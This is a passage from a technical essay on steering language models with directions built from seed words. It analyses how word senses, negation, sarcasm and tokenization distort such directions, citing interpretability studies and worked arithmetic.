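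The study can't show how much of the baseline's error comes from word senses, token splitting or spelling. Choosing nouns with a dominant sense reduces errors from word senses but doesn't eliminate them. Wang and colleagues don't report which words their models split into several tokens, or compare those words with whole ones. They also don't say whether they looked up each word with a leading space or a capital letter, and using the wrong version could by itself have made the baseline fail.

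Guha's work suggests that differences between rows contain some meaning. Guha took the row for "king", subtracted "man" and added "woman". The row for "queen" was among the 40 nearest to the result, but it was not the nearest, even after Guha excluded tokens containing "king", "woman" or "women". A vector that points only loosely towards its concept could still move the text towards that concept, while the rest of the vector makes the text worse.

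We also don't know whether the comparison extends from nouns to traits. Wang and colleagues used their clue-list method to make Llama more honest, with "honest" as the target and "sycophantic", "hedge" and "sidestep" as the source words. On prompts where a user makes a leading claim, the score rose from 0.39 without steering to 1.54 with it. They call these results preliminary, and they didn't test a seed-word direction on the same prompts, though it would probably do badly, since it struggled even with concrete nouns.

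## Words with several senses

Wang and colleagues tested nouns with one dominant sense, but *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) cites an estimate that over 80% of frequent English words are ambiguous. A seed list for justice might contain "fair", "just" and "right", but "fair" can also mean a funfair, "just" can mean "only", and "right" can mean the opposite of left. If a word's table row also encodes its other senses, they enter the steering direction too.

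### The weighted-sum result

The best evidence about what such a vector contains comes from static word vectors, such as word2vec and GloVe. These methods learn one vector per word from the words that occur near it. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, started from a thought experiment. Someone goes through the training text and relabels every "tie" by its sense, as tie1 for the garment, tie2 for the drawn match and so on. They then train a vector for each new label while holding all other vectors fixed. For a word w with two senses, s₁ and s₂, Arora and colleagues proved that

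v(w) ≈ f₁/(f₁ + f₂) · v(s₁) + f₂/(f₁ + f₂) · v(s₂)

where f₁ and f₂ count how often each sense occurs. The word's vector is approximately a sum of its sense vectors, weighted by frequency.

The proof assumes a simple model of text, in which a topic vector c drifts slowly and the probability of each word w is proportional to exp(c · v(w)). In this model, a word's vector is roughly the average of the vectors of the words around it, after a linear transformation that is the same for all words. If 70% of a word's occurrences have the first sense, 70% of the contexts in that average come from the first sense, which gives the weights in the formula.

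Arora and colleagues tested the prediction by creating artificial ambiguous words, merging random pairs of words into single tokens throughout Wikipedia. They then trained new vectors and compared them with the predicted sums. With 10 merged pairs, the average cosine similarity for GloVe was 0.91. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still 0.77.

For real words, they approximated each sense vector from WordNet's definition and example sentences. The average cosine between a word's vector and the nearest combination of its sense vectors was 0.72 to 0.76. This is weaker evidence because the test allowed any weights and so doesn't check whether they match the senses' frequencies.

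Arora and colleagues also recovered senses from the vectors alone, by writing each vector as a sum of at most five of about 2,000 shared topic directions. For "tie", these directions lay near words for clothing, league seasons, goalless matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The direction near opera singers is a mistake, which they say is common for the final one or two directions.

The weights determine how strongly the word's vector represents each sense. If two sense vectors with weights f₁ and f₂ have equal length and are at right angles, the word's cosine with the first is f₁/√(f₁² + f₂²). A sense with 70% of the uses gets a cosine of 0.92 and the other sense gets 0.39, while a sense with 10% of the uses gets only 0.11. A seed word whose relevant sense is rare therefore contributes little of the concept, even if a reader would immediately recognise the intended meaning.

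### Does it carry over to a language model?

Arora and colleagues tested only static vectors, which are learned differently from a language model's token vectors. The model's unembedding table is the closer match to their setting. The softmax makes a token's probability proportional to exp(h · u), where h is the final hidden state and u is the token's row in the table. The proof uses the same formula with the topic vector in place of h. But it also assumes that neighbouring words share nearly the same topic vector, whereas a model's final hidden state can change sharply from one token to the next, for instance when the grammar requires a noun.

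The argument is weaker for the input table. Training adjusts a token's input row using all the passages in which the token occurs, so common senses should influence it more than rare ones. But each adjustment also depends on the layers above, and the result need not be a weighted average of sense vectors. The row could serve mainly to identify the word to later layers.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, give some indirect evidence that input rows carry information about meaning. They took the rows for 1,049 everyday items from over 40 language models, clustered similar rows and compared the clusters with 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from classic psychology experiments. The input rows scored about 0.45 on average, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Hidden states from each model's best layer scored about 0.55, and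 word2vec and GloVe scored about the same. Input rows therefore contain much of the category information that static vectors do. But ambiguous words are rare in the data, so the study doesn't test whether the rows mix senses.

Svozil (2026), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, writes the vector for "bank" as a weighted sum of three senses (a financial institution, a riverside and a seat), but applies this only to static vectors. The paper claims more cautiously that a language model's row for a token can reflect what the token's many occurrences share. It seems reasonable to expect rows to mix senses to some degree, but not to assume that the weights equal the senses' frequencies.

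### What averaging does to the other senses

Suppose that the rows do mix senses, and that each of n seed words has a row of length 1:

e(wᵢ) = a·c + b·rᵢ

Here c is the direction of the wanted concept, and rᵢ is the direction of the word's other sense, at right angles to c. Since the row has length 1, a² + b² = 1. The average of the seeds is

v = a·c + (b/n) Σ rᵢ

The wanted part keeps its full size, a. If the other senses are also at right angles to each other, their sum has length √n, which gives

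cos(v, c) = a/√(a² + b²/n)

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the cosine rises from 0.60 with one seed to 0.79 with three. The justice list is fairly close to this case, because the unintended senses of its words (a funfair, "only" and the opposite of left) have little in common.

A finance list of "bank", "deposit" and "float" does worse. All three words also have a water-related sense (a river bank, a deposit of silt, a floating boat). If these senses share one direction r, the average is a·c + b·r, which is no better than a single seed, and the cosine stays at 0.60 however many such words the list contains.

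Most lists probably fall between these extremes. If ρ is the average cosine between pairs of other senses, then

cos(v, c) = a/√(a² + b²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

| Number of seeds | Unrelated other senses (ρ = 0) | Somewhat related (ρ = 0.3) | Identical (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

In the middle column, the cosine cannot exceed 0.81, so even a slight overlap limits how much a longer list can help. The same formula applies to anything else the rows share, including spelling features.

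Assuming that unrelated senses have directions at right angles is a sensible default. Svozil notes that two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which is 0.025 for GPT-2-XL's 1,600 dimensions. But people don't choose seed words at random, and words that share one sense may well share another. Even in the justice list, "just" and "right" can both refer to time, as in "just after" and "right after".

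A cosine of 0.79 also leaves quite a lot of unwanted material in the direction. In the justice average, each of the three other senses has size 0.8/3, or about 0.27, compared with 0.6 for justice, so steering would push towards each of them 44% as strongly as towards justice. In the finance average, the water sense has size 0.8, so it is a third stronger than finance. The justice average spreads its error over three directions, which probably makes it less noticeable in the text than one large error would be.

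The calculation so far gives every seed the same share of the concept. This is unrealistic for "just", which people mostly use to mean "only" or "recently". Suppose the row for "just" has a cosine of 0.05 with justice, while the rows for "fair" and "right" keep 0.6. Adding "just" to the other two seeds then lowers the average's cosine with justice from 0.73 to 0.64.

Subtracting an opposing list removes an unwanted sense only if both lists contain it to the same degree. For example, if "right" and "left" are seeds for a political direction, subtracting one row from the other keeps the spatial contrast as well as the political one, because the words are opposites in both senses. These results follow mathematically from the assumed form of the rows, and the values of a, b and ρ are invented.

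### The bank of the river

One completion that Wang and colleagues published shows this kind of error. The prompt is "The government moved public reserves to the", and the aim is to steer from "treasury" to "bank".

| Steering | Completion |
|---|---|
| None | treasury for safekeeping. |
| Seed-word direction | bank of the river, away from the rising flood. |
| Clue-list direction | bank for safekeeping. |

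The seed-word direction produced the right word, "bank", in the wrong sense. If steering had only made the string "bank" more likely, the model should have used the surrounding text to continue with the financial meaning, as it did under the clue-list direction. So the seed-word direction either pushed towards rivers or disrupted the model's use of the context.

The subtraction itself could have caused the push. The source and target words come from the same area of meaning, so the rows for "bank" and "treasury" probably share a large finance component, and the subtraction removes most of it.

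For example, suppose "bank" consists of 0.92 finance and 0.39 river, as it would if 70% of its uses were financial, and "treasury" consists of 0.8 finance and 0.6 of something specific to treasuries. Subtracting "treasury" from "bank" leaves 0.12 finance, 0.39 river and −0.6 of the treasury-specific part, so the river component is about three times the size of the finance component. Real rows are probably less extreme, because the financial sense of "bank" also includes things that "treasury" lacks, such as tellers and savings accounts, and these would remain after the subtraction. The clue-list direction avoids most of the problem because clues like "teller" make the sense clear before the hidden state is recorded.

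The completion shows that a seed-word direction can produce a word in the wrong sense even when the sentence favours the right one. Wang and colleagues had tried to filter out ambiguous words by requiring each target's dominant sense to account for at least 70% of its uses according to WordNet. Surprisingly, "bank" passed, although it is the standard example of an ambiguous word. WordNet's frequencies also may not match those in the text that Llama learned from.

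The example is one of five published completions, so it can't show how often the error occurs or what caused it. The seed-word direction also raised perplexity considerably, so the mention of a river could come from general damage to the text. Comparing ambiguous and unambiguous seeds would help, but Wang and colleagues' selection left out the clearly ambiguous words this requires. A more direct check would be to measure whether steering raises the probability of "river" before the model has written "bank".

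### Same word or same meaning

If the layers above the table quickly replaced a word's spelling with its meaning in context, a mixture of senses in the row would matter less. Ait Hou and Hwa measured how far this happens in nine models, from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to Llama 2, with 70 billion. They took 407 ambiguous nouns and verbs from a collection of sentences in which people had labelled each word's sense. They then compared the model's activity on pairs of sentences, at the position of the word in question. The pairs were of four kinds:

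- the same word in the same sense
- the same word in different senses, such as "bank" for money and "bank" for a riverside
- different words with the same meaning, using WordNet synonyms
- different words with different meanings

The measurements come from inside the feed-forward part of each layer. In all nine models, activity was more similar for the same word in different senses than for synonyms. To measure the size of this effect, Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted the average similarity for synonyms from the average for the same word in different senses, then divided the result by the gap between the first and last kinds of pair. A value of 0 means that sharing a word and sharing a meaning have equal effects, and 1 means that the word form explains all of the similarity.

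| Model | First layer | Lowest layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Context greatly reduces the influence of spelling but does not eliminate it in any of these models. The study may overstate that influence somewhat, because synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, and any difference in meaning lowers the similarity between them. It also concerns models reading text that contains the word, so it is only indirectly relevant to an added vector.

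Ait Hou and Hwa found a similar pattern in sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's hidden state as a small number of active features, ideally with one concept per feature. In GPT-2, between 18% and 32% of the features that were active on an ambiguous word responded about equally to both of its senses. Quadrupling the number of features hardly changed this proportion. Researchers also steer with such features, and steering with one that responds to both senses would presumably affect text about both.

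However, a feature can respond about equally to both senses of a word without representing that particular word. Ait Hou and Hwa's main example does this for 232 words, including "church", "kick" and "cell", and is active on 47.5% of all inputs. They describe it as encoding the form of words, but a feature that broad can't identify any one spelling, and it may track something grammatical instead. The range of 18% to 32% is therefore a better measure of how many features don't distinguish between senses than of how many encode spelling.

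### The "Apple" test

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) tested whether one ambiguous word can stand for two concepts at once. They claim more broadly that running a word like "France" through a model gives a direction that also detects indirect references, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". They collected 50 descriptions, such as "The fruit associated with Newton's discovery of gravity", for each of four fruits and four companies, with apple in both groups. They then used directions obtained from the names to classify the descriptions.

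Accuracy was 69% with a single "Apple" direction for both the fruit and the company, and 65.7% with separate directions for "Fruit apple" and "Company Apple". Saurez and colleagues conclude that the same representation contains both meanings, and that context changes how strongly each is present without selecting one.

The accuracy figures fit that explanation but don't establish it. With one direction for both meanings, the classifier has one fewer possible answer and doesn't have to distinguish the fruit from the company, which makes the task easier. The combined direction could therefore score higher even if it represented one of the meanings poorly. The directions come from the outputs of attention heads, the separate units within a layer's attention part, after the model has processed the word, rather than from rows of the table. A direction that covers both meanings is useful for recognising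 either, but steering with it would add both.

### Can context settle the sense?

One could defend seed words by arguing that language models routinely handle ambiguity. A model uses the surrounding words to determine the sense of "bank", and perhaps it does the same with an added vector.

The reply is most plausible when the vector is added at the first layer, at moderate strength. Every layer can then process it, and Svozil points out that the layers need not preserve the weighted sum. Ait Hou and Hwa's experiments also show that the distinction between senses affects the output. Unsteered GPT-2 favoured words suited to the correct sense 73% of the time. Replacing the activity of the neurons that best distinguish the senses with its average lowered this accuracy by 8 percentage points. Doing the same to neurons that don't respond to sense lowered it by less than 1 point.

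But early steering has the drawbacks described earlier. It also adds an average of several rows at every position in the text, whereas the model learned to interpret one ambiguous word in one place. We might expect the model to resolve the sense of the average equally well, but this has not been established.

A vector added later has fewer layers to interpret it, and after the last one only the direct path remains. Leaving normalisation aside, the difference between the logits of "money" and "river" after steering is

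(u(money) − u(river)) · h + α(u(money) − u(river)) · v

The first term is the preference that comes from the context, and the second comes from the steering vector. If v favours both words equally, the second term is zero and the context still determines the preference. If v favours "river", the context determines it only up to a certain steering strength. For example, if the context favours "money" by 3 and each unit of strength favours "river" by 0.5, the preference reverses once the strength exceeds 6. The finance list with a shared water sense would favour "river" in this way, and so would the difference between "bank" and "treasury" if its finance component mostly cancelled.

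If Saurez and colleagues' account is correct, the problem is worse in the middle layers too. If context works by changing how strongly each sense is present, then an added river component affects later layers in the same way as evidence that the text is about rivers. Those layers would have to remove it, and nothing marks it as a mistake. In the river-bank example, the sense was not corrected, even though the sentence was about public reserves and about 20 layers remained.

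Steering also conflicts with relying on context to select the intended sense. To turn "treasury" into "bank", the vector has to override the context, which favors "treasury". A vector strong enough to do that may also override the context's support for the financial sense. The range of strengths that produce "bank" in its financial sense is wider when the direction contains little of the unwanted sense.

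An opening such as "They finally arrived at the" mentions neither money nor rivers, so the balance of senses in the vector can influence which sense of "bank" the model uses, even at low strength. An evaluation that uses only openings about money would miss this error.

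## Negated words and sarcasm

The surrounding words can also reverse what a word contributes without changing its sense. "Safe" has its ordinary meaning in "the bridge is not safe", but the sentence is a warning. This causes problems when a seed is a negated phrase, when a direction scores text that contains a negation, when someone subtracts a direction hoping to get its opposite, or when the text is sarcastic.

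None of the experiments described below tests a seed-word direction on negated or sarcastic text. They study contextual directions and how models process "not" in a sentence. The results for negated seeds and for subtraction come from arithmetic, and most of the claims about sarcasm are untested expectations.

### Averages have no word order

Suppose someone enters the phrase "safe, not dangerous" as a seed for safety. Leaving spacing and punctuation aside, the average of its rows is

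v = (1/3)(e(safe) + e(not) + e(dangerous))

The phrase "dangerous, not safe" has the same three rows, so it has the same average. Subtracting one phrase's average from the other's would give a vector of zeros.

Even a short phrase such as "not safe" can produce a direction that promotes the word it negates. If the embedding rows for "not" and "safe" have length 1 and are at right angles, their average has a cosine of 1/√2, or 0.71, with "safe", so steering with it would promote "safe". If "dangerous" has a cosine of 0.6 with "safe" and 0 with "not", its cosine with the average is 0.42, which makes the seed "not safe" closer to "safe" than to "dangerous". Adding "not" to both words also makes them more similar, because "not safe" and "not dangerous" have a cosine of 0.80, compared with 0.6 for "safe" and "dangerous".

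Adding more negated phrases makes the direction mostly represent "not". In a list such as "not safe", "not secure" and "not reliable", half the tokens are "not", and each adjective occurs once. If the adjectives' rows are at right angles, the average has a cosine of 0.87 with "not" for three phrases and 0.95 for ten.

Subtracting the plain word doesn't help either. The seed "not safe" minus the seed "safe" is ½(e(not) − e(safe)), which points away from "safe" but also away from "dangerous" (cosine −0.42). If a seed is the sum of a phrase's rows instead of their average, the same subtraction leaves only e(not), whatever the adjective.

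### Minus a word is not its opposite

Someone who wants text about danger might subtract a direction for "safe". But "safe" and "dangerous" both describe risk and occur in similar sentences, so their rows probably have much in common, and the subtraction removes this common part too.

The table gives the logit changes for a tied model at a steering strength of 1, ignoring normalisation. Both rows and all the steering vectors have length 1, and the cosine between the two rows is 0.6.

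| Steering vector, before scaling | "safe" | "dangerous" | Unrelated word |
|---|---|---|---|
| −e(safe) | −1.00 | −0.60 | 0 |
| e(dangerous) | +0.60 | +1.00 | 0 |
| e(dangerous) − e(safe) | −0.45 | +0.45 | 0 |
| e(dangerous) − 0.6 e(safe) | 0 | +0.80 | 0 |

Subtracting "safe" makes "dangerous" more likely relative to "safe", but it makes both words less likely relative to everything else. At a strength of 5, the odds of "dangerous" against an unrelated word fall by a factor of e³, or about 20, so the model would probably switch to another topic.

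The usual fix is to subtract the row for "safe" from the row for "dangerous". The resulting direction raises "dangerous" and lowers "safe", but it is fairly weak. It needs more than twice the strength to raise "dangerous" as much as the "dangerous" row alone would, and the added strength also amplifies every other difference between the two rows. The last line of the table shows a compromise, in which only the part of "dangerous" that lies along "safe" is removed. This promotes "dangerous" more strongly than full subtraction does but no longer suppresses "safe".

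The value of 0.6 is invented and probably high, since Guha found most rows in Llama 2 7B to be nearly at right angles. At a cosine of 0.1, subtracting "safe" would still lower "dangerous", but only slightly, and the difference would move the two words by 0.67 in opposite directions. Subtracting a word can promote its antonym by the direct path only if their rows have a negative cosine.

Some evidence suggests that opposed lists contain a usable contrast. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied positive and negative adjectives, such as "wonderful" and "dreadful", in older models in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. The two groups were already visibly separate in the token embeddings of the smallest GPT-2. An algorithm that sorted adjectives into two clusters without labels then classified new adjectives with 100% accuracy and verbs with 83%. It scored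 50% on adverbs, no better than chance, and did well on them only when applied to the middle layers.

Tigges and colleagues also added multiples of a sentiment direction to the first layer while the model continued a glowing film review. As they made the multiple more negative, the continuations gradually became more negative too, and at −17 they were extremely negative without losing all coherence. Here subtraction produced the opposite sentiment because the direction contrasted good words with bad ones, whereas a direction for "good" alone has no negative pole. However, this was one prompt in a 2019 model, and the adjectives' vectors came from sentences the model had started to process, not directly from the embedding table.

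Subtraction also does not determine which opposite is meant. Something that is not a gas may be a solid or a liquid, and the row for "gas" gives no reason to prefer either.

### Keeping a word out of the text

Subtraction is better suited to the more modest goal of stopping the model from using a word. Stolfo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, tried this with Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B. To get a vector for including a word, they took 20 requests, usually on unrelated subjects, and added an instruction such as "please include the word X" to each. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, subtracted the state for the same request without the instruction, and averaged the differences. Adding the resulting vector made the model use the word more often.

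To exclude a word, they first followed the same procedure with instructions not to use it. When they multiplied the resulting vectors by the unembedding table, many of them gave high scores to the forbidden word. The vector for excluding "fish" promoted "fish", "Fish" and "marine", and the vector for excluding "Europe" promoted "Europe" and "European". But the vector for excluding "adult" promoted "youth" and "Children", which are sensible alternatives.

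They then subtracted the inclusion vector, which made unwanted words significantly less frequent in both models, whether or not the prompt also contained a written instruction to avoid them. In one example, a user asked for the steps of a procedure without the word "step". The unsteered model wrote "By following these steps", while the steered model wrote "By following this comprehensive guide". In a direct comparison, subtracting inclusion vectors avoided the words more reliably than adding exclusion vectors and produced less degenerate text. Answer quality hardly changed at the chosen strengths but declined gradually as the strength increased.

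The exclusion vectors show that a direction taken from context can still fail to reflect a negation. Although the model had processed the whole instruction in order, the difference between hidden states still pointed toward the forbidden word. Similarly, the seed "not safe" still has a cosine of 0.71 with "safe".

The successful subtraction supports a narrow use of seed words. Stolfo and colleagues measured whether a particular word appeared, and they steered in late layers, where much of the effect should come through the direct path. Subtracting the word's unembedding row at a similar layer would probably also suppress the word, but removing "safe" from a text this way would not make the text any more about danger.

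### Scoring negated text

A direction can also cause errors when someone uses it to score text. Suppose a sentence's score is the sum of v · e(w) over its words. "Not" then contributes the same number, v · e(not), wherever it occurs. That number would have to be negative enough to outweigh the positive score of "safe" in "not safe" and positive enough to outweigh the negative score of "dangerous" in "not dangerous". No number can be both, so no choice of seed words can make an additive score handle negation.

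In practice, v usually scores hidden states, which later layers have already adjusted for the sentence. Tigges and colleagues observed this in the smallest GPT-2 model with sentences such as "You never fail. Don't doubt it." At each layer, they projected the hidden states at words like "fail" and "doubt" onto their sentiment direction. The scores started negative and became positive within a few layers. Between the first and tenth layers, the score changed sign in 78% to 100% of 27 examples, depending on how they computed the direction.

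They also found neurons that seemed to take part. One in layer 3 responded to "hesitate" after a negation, and one in layer 5 responded to negative words after contractions such as "didn't". An attention head in layer 1 attended from "hesitate" to the preceding word if it was "not", but not if it was "always". These results are dated and come from a small set of 27 examples, but they suggest that even a direction built from single words may handle negation correctly if applied at a late enough layer.

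In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran true and false statements through Llama 2 models, along with the same statements containing "not". In early layers of the 13B model, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles in the middle layers and aligned in later ones.

One proposed explanation is that part of the signal represents how closely terms are associated rather than whether a statement is true. Beijing and China are closely associated in both "Beijing is in China", which is true, and "Beijing is not in China", which is false. The probabilities fit this explanation. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model's most likely country was France. Truth correlated with the text's probability at 0.85 for plain statements about cities and at −0.63 for negated ones.

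Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into a formula with two directions. They approximate the hidden state at the end of a statement on a given topic as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the topic's average, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

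The formula shows why a direction learned from affirmative statements alone can fail. The difference between true and false affirmative statements is 2(t_G + t_P), and for negated statements it is 2(t_G − t_P). If one uses t_G + t_P as the truth direction, the gap it measures between true and false negated statements is

2(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If the two directions have equal length, the gap is zero, and the classifier can't separate true statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, the classifier labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. This would also explain Marks and Tegmark's observation, if t_P is longer in early layers and t_G is longer in later ones.

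Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in several models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. In Llama 3 8B, t_G alone separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98, meaning that a random true statement had a 98% chance of scoring higher than a random false one.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of classifier worked well on both. A good score on affirmative text therefore does not guarantee a good score on negated text at the same layer.

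The obvious remedy is to include negated examples when building a contextual direction. Marks and Tegmark found that this made their classifiers more accurate on new topics, mostly because they did better on other negated statements. The negated examples also improved steering. Marks and Tegmark measured how far a direction could make a model label false statements as true, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full confidence). Adding negated statements about cities raised the effect from 0.77 to 0.85 for the 13B model.

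But a similar change made steering worse. Adding "smaller than" comparisons to a set of "larger than" comparisons reduced the steering effect from 0.71 to 0.26 in the same model, even though it made the classifiers more accurate on the test statements. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and don't explain it. Other changes have also made a direction better for classification but worse for steering.

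A seed list cannot include such examples because its words come without sentences. A direction made by subtracting "false" and "wrong" from "true" and "correct" may well resemble one learned only from affirmative text, but this is only a guess.

### How models process "not"

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines how models combine "not" with the word it applies to, using prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, attention first copied information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". Attention in the middle layers then carried a combined representation of "not an amphibian" to the end of the prompt, where it promoted suitable answers such as "mammal". In more than 80% of examples, the output of these middle layers favoured words related to the negated phrase. They also suppressed the rejected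 concept, but less strongly.

This process depends on "not" being next to a particular word, but a seed-word direction that contains the row for "not" has no such word to attach it to. Adding the direction at every position gives the early layers a little of "not" even at words that nobody meant to negate. The result might resemble negation at random places, or just more uses of "not", and neither would give the meaning of the original phrase.

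Language models also often mishandle negation in ordinary text. Zhou and colleagues tested whether six models gave a higher logit to the correct answer than to a wrong one. The models were right on 92% to 97% of affirmative prompts but only 45% to 58% of negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. One typical error was "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Yet adding the negation moved the logits in the right direction at least 95% of the time. Late attention layers seem to have overridden the correct processing by promoting words that usually go with the rest of the prompt. When Zhou and colleagues blocked these layers' access to most of the prompt, Llama's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%.

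More recent models have the same weakness. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers to questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Among cases where the model had answered the original question correctly, eight models repeated that answer to the negated question 37% to 71% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. Models repeated the answer more often when they were more confident in it originally.

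Yoon and colleagues also found a direction for negation. In Gemma 3 12B, they subtracted the hidden state for each plain question from the state for its negated version, at the last prompt token. By the middle layers, these differences were similar whatever the question's topic, with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to their mean. Subtracting the mean difference from the state for a negated question restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

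The table row for "not" is unlikely to do the same job as this direction. The effect of "not" reached the last token mostly through other words, such as "the capital of", and hardly at all directly, so the direction reflects many layers of processing. It causes later layers to retrieve less of the original answer and promote another candidate of the same type, such as "Paris", but it doesn't specify which one.

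Zhou and colleagues consider the combined "not Y" representation more important than suppression, whereas Yoon and colleagues give suppression a central role and attribute many failures to its being too weak. The tasks may explain part of this difference, because "not an amphibian" leaves a few natural alternatives, while "not the capital of Spain" applies to almost anything. In both accounts, the rejected word starts with an advantage that the model has to overcome.

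Steering can add to this advantage. Suppose the text so far is "The inspector said the bridge was not" and someone steers towards "safe" to make the model sound reassuring. Through the direct path, the logit of "safe" rises by the same amount as it would without the "not". If the model writes "safe", the sentence means the opposite of what the person wanted. A test that measures only the probability of the target word, as Billa's does, would count this as a success. The later layers could in principle respond to the negation and prevent the error, but they fail so often on ordinary negated prompts that relying on them seems unwise.

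### Negating prefixes

English also negates words with prefixes, as in "unsafe", "dishonest" and "inaccurate". If the tokenizer keeps such a word whole, the word has its own embedding row, and training can give that row the negated meaning. The word then behaves like any other antonym. If the tokenizer splits the word, averaging the pieces causes the same problem as with "not", because the result stays close to the word being negated. For example, the average of "dis" and "honest" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "honest" if the two rows have equal length and are at right angles.

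Suppressing a negated word can also weaken the word it negates. Suppose a direction is the mean of three honesty seeds, including "honest", minus the mean of three opposing seeds, including "dishonest". The row for "honest" has a weight of 1/3 in the first mean. If "dishonest" splits into "dis" and "honest", as above, the same row has a weight of 1/6 in the second, so the subtraction cancels half the weight of the most obvious honesty seed. It also subtracts the row for "dis", which is shared by every word containing that piece, whether or not the piece negates anything.

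Prefixes such as "in-" aren't reliable signs of negation. "Invaluable" means very valuable, and "in" is also a common preposition. A tokenizer may also split a word somewhere other than after the prefix, and then none of the pieces may resemble the word without its prefix.

Models reading whole text can handle most negated words that a tokenizer splits, because their early layers combine the pieces. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2024) tested language models with different tokenizers on negating prefixes and suffixes. The tokenizers often split words at linguistically implausible points, but the models could on the whole reliably recognise the negated meaning. Better splitting didn't always go with better detection of negation. These results give little support for using split seed words, because a direction built from seed words skips the processing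 that let the models recognise negation.

### Sarcasm

Negation has a word or prefix to look for, but sarcasm needs no such marker. Every word in "Great, another flat tyre" could occur in a sincere sentence, and the sarcasm is recognizable because people don't enjoy flat tyres. A 2013 paper, cited in *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning* (2025), describes sarcasm as a contrast between positive sentiment and a negative situation. *RAM-SD* (2026), which presents a system for detecting sarcasm, argues that the task requires reasoning about context and knowledge of the world.

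An additive score from a list of positive seeds would therefore rate the sentence as positive, mainly because of "great". Adding "flat" and "tyre" to the negative list would correct this score but make others wrong, since a mechanic may be happy to see another flat tyre. Braun gives a related example for toxicity: "He called me an idiot, but he was just joking." The insult counts fully towards the score, although the rest of the sentence greatly weakens it.

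Later layers can help only to a limited extent, because each position in these models draws only on itself and earlier positions. "Not" normally comes before the word it negates, so the hidden state at "safe" can reflect it. In the flat-tyre sentence, "great" comes before the mention of the tyre, so the hidden state at "great" cannot reflect the tyre at any layer. The same is true of "idiot" in Braun's example. A score averaged over all positions includes these uncorrected states.

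It probably makes more sense to score the end of a sentence. Tigges and colleagues found that models store information about sentiment at punctuation marks and other neutral tokens, and later use it from there. Removing the sentiment direction from hidden states throughout a set of film reviews reduced the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying them by 76%. Removing it only at commas reduced that accuracy by 36%. By the final full stop, a model has processed everything it needs to recognise the sarcasm, but it may not reverse the score along a sentiment direction.

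*RAM-SD* reports that language models are currently the best sarcasm detectors, but that their results depend on the wording of the prompt and they have trouble with cultural nuances. Some of their hidden states must therefore differ between sarcastic and sincere text. That difference might lie in a separate direction and not change the sentiment score. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) applies linear probes to a related case. Comparing the sentiment scores of the same words in sincere and sarcastic contexts, layer by layer, would show how sarcasm affects them.

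Steering towards positive words could also produce sarcasm. Suppose the prompt is a complaint about a cancelled train and someone adds a direction made from "great", "lovely" and "wonderful". The direct path makes these words more likely, but the context still describes something annoying. Sarcasm is the easiest way to fit "lovely" into such a text, so the steering could make the complaint more bitter. A judge that counts positive words would miss this, but one that rates the speaker's attitude might detect it.

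In a list meant to produce sarcasm, the words "sarcastic" and "ironic" name the tone, but sarcastic people seldom use them. By Braun's argument about associations, steering with their rows should more readily produce text that mentions sarcasm than text that is sarcastic. Words that often appear in sarcastic remarks, such as "sure" and "obviously", are no better, because they are just as common in sincere ones. Neither kind of word captures the mismatch between what a sarcastic person says and the situation.

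## Words split into several tokens

Many words don't have their own row in the embedding table. Tokenizers usually keep frequent words whole but split rarer ones into pieces, and the table has a row for each piece instead. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "abhorrence", which Qwen 3's tokenizer splits into "ab", "hor" and "rence".

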